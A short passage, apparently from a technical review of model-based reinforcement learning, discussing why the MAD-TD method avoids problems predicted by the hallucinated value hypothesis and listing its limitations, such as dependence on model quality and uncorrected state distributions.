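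This success is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the hallucinated value hypothesis, because MAD-TD updates the values of real states towards those of predicted ones. MAD-TD probably avoids the problem because its predicted states are only one step from real ones and make up a small part of the data, so their values are rarely arbitrary. In Borderworld, by contrast, the agent could never visit the simulated states.

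MAD-TD still depends on learning a good model during training, and its performance fell steadily with smaller models. It corrects the choice of action but not the choice of state, since every prediction starts from a state that some earlier policy visited. If the current policy would mostly visit other states, the values there remain uncorrected. MAD-TD also did worse than a model-free competitor on some simple tasks, which Voelcker and colleagues attribute to a network too large for the problem.
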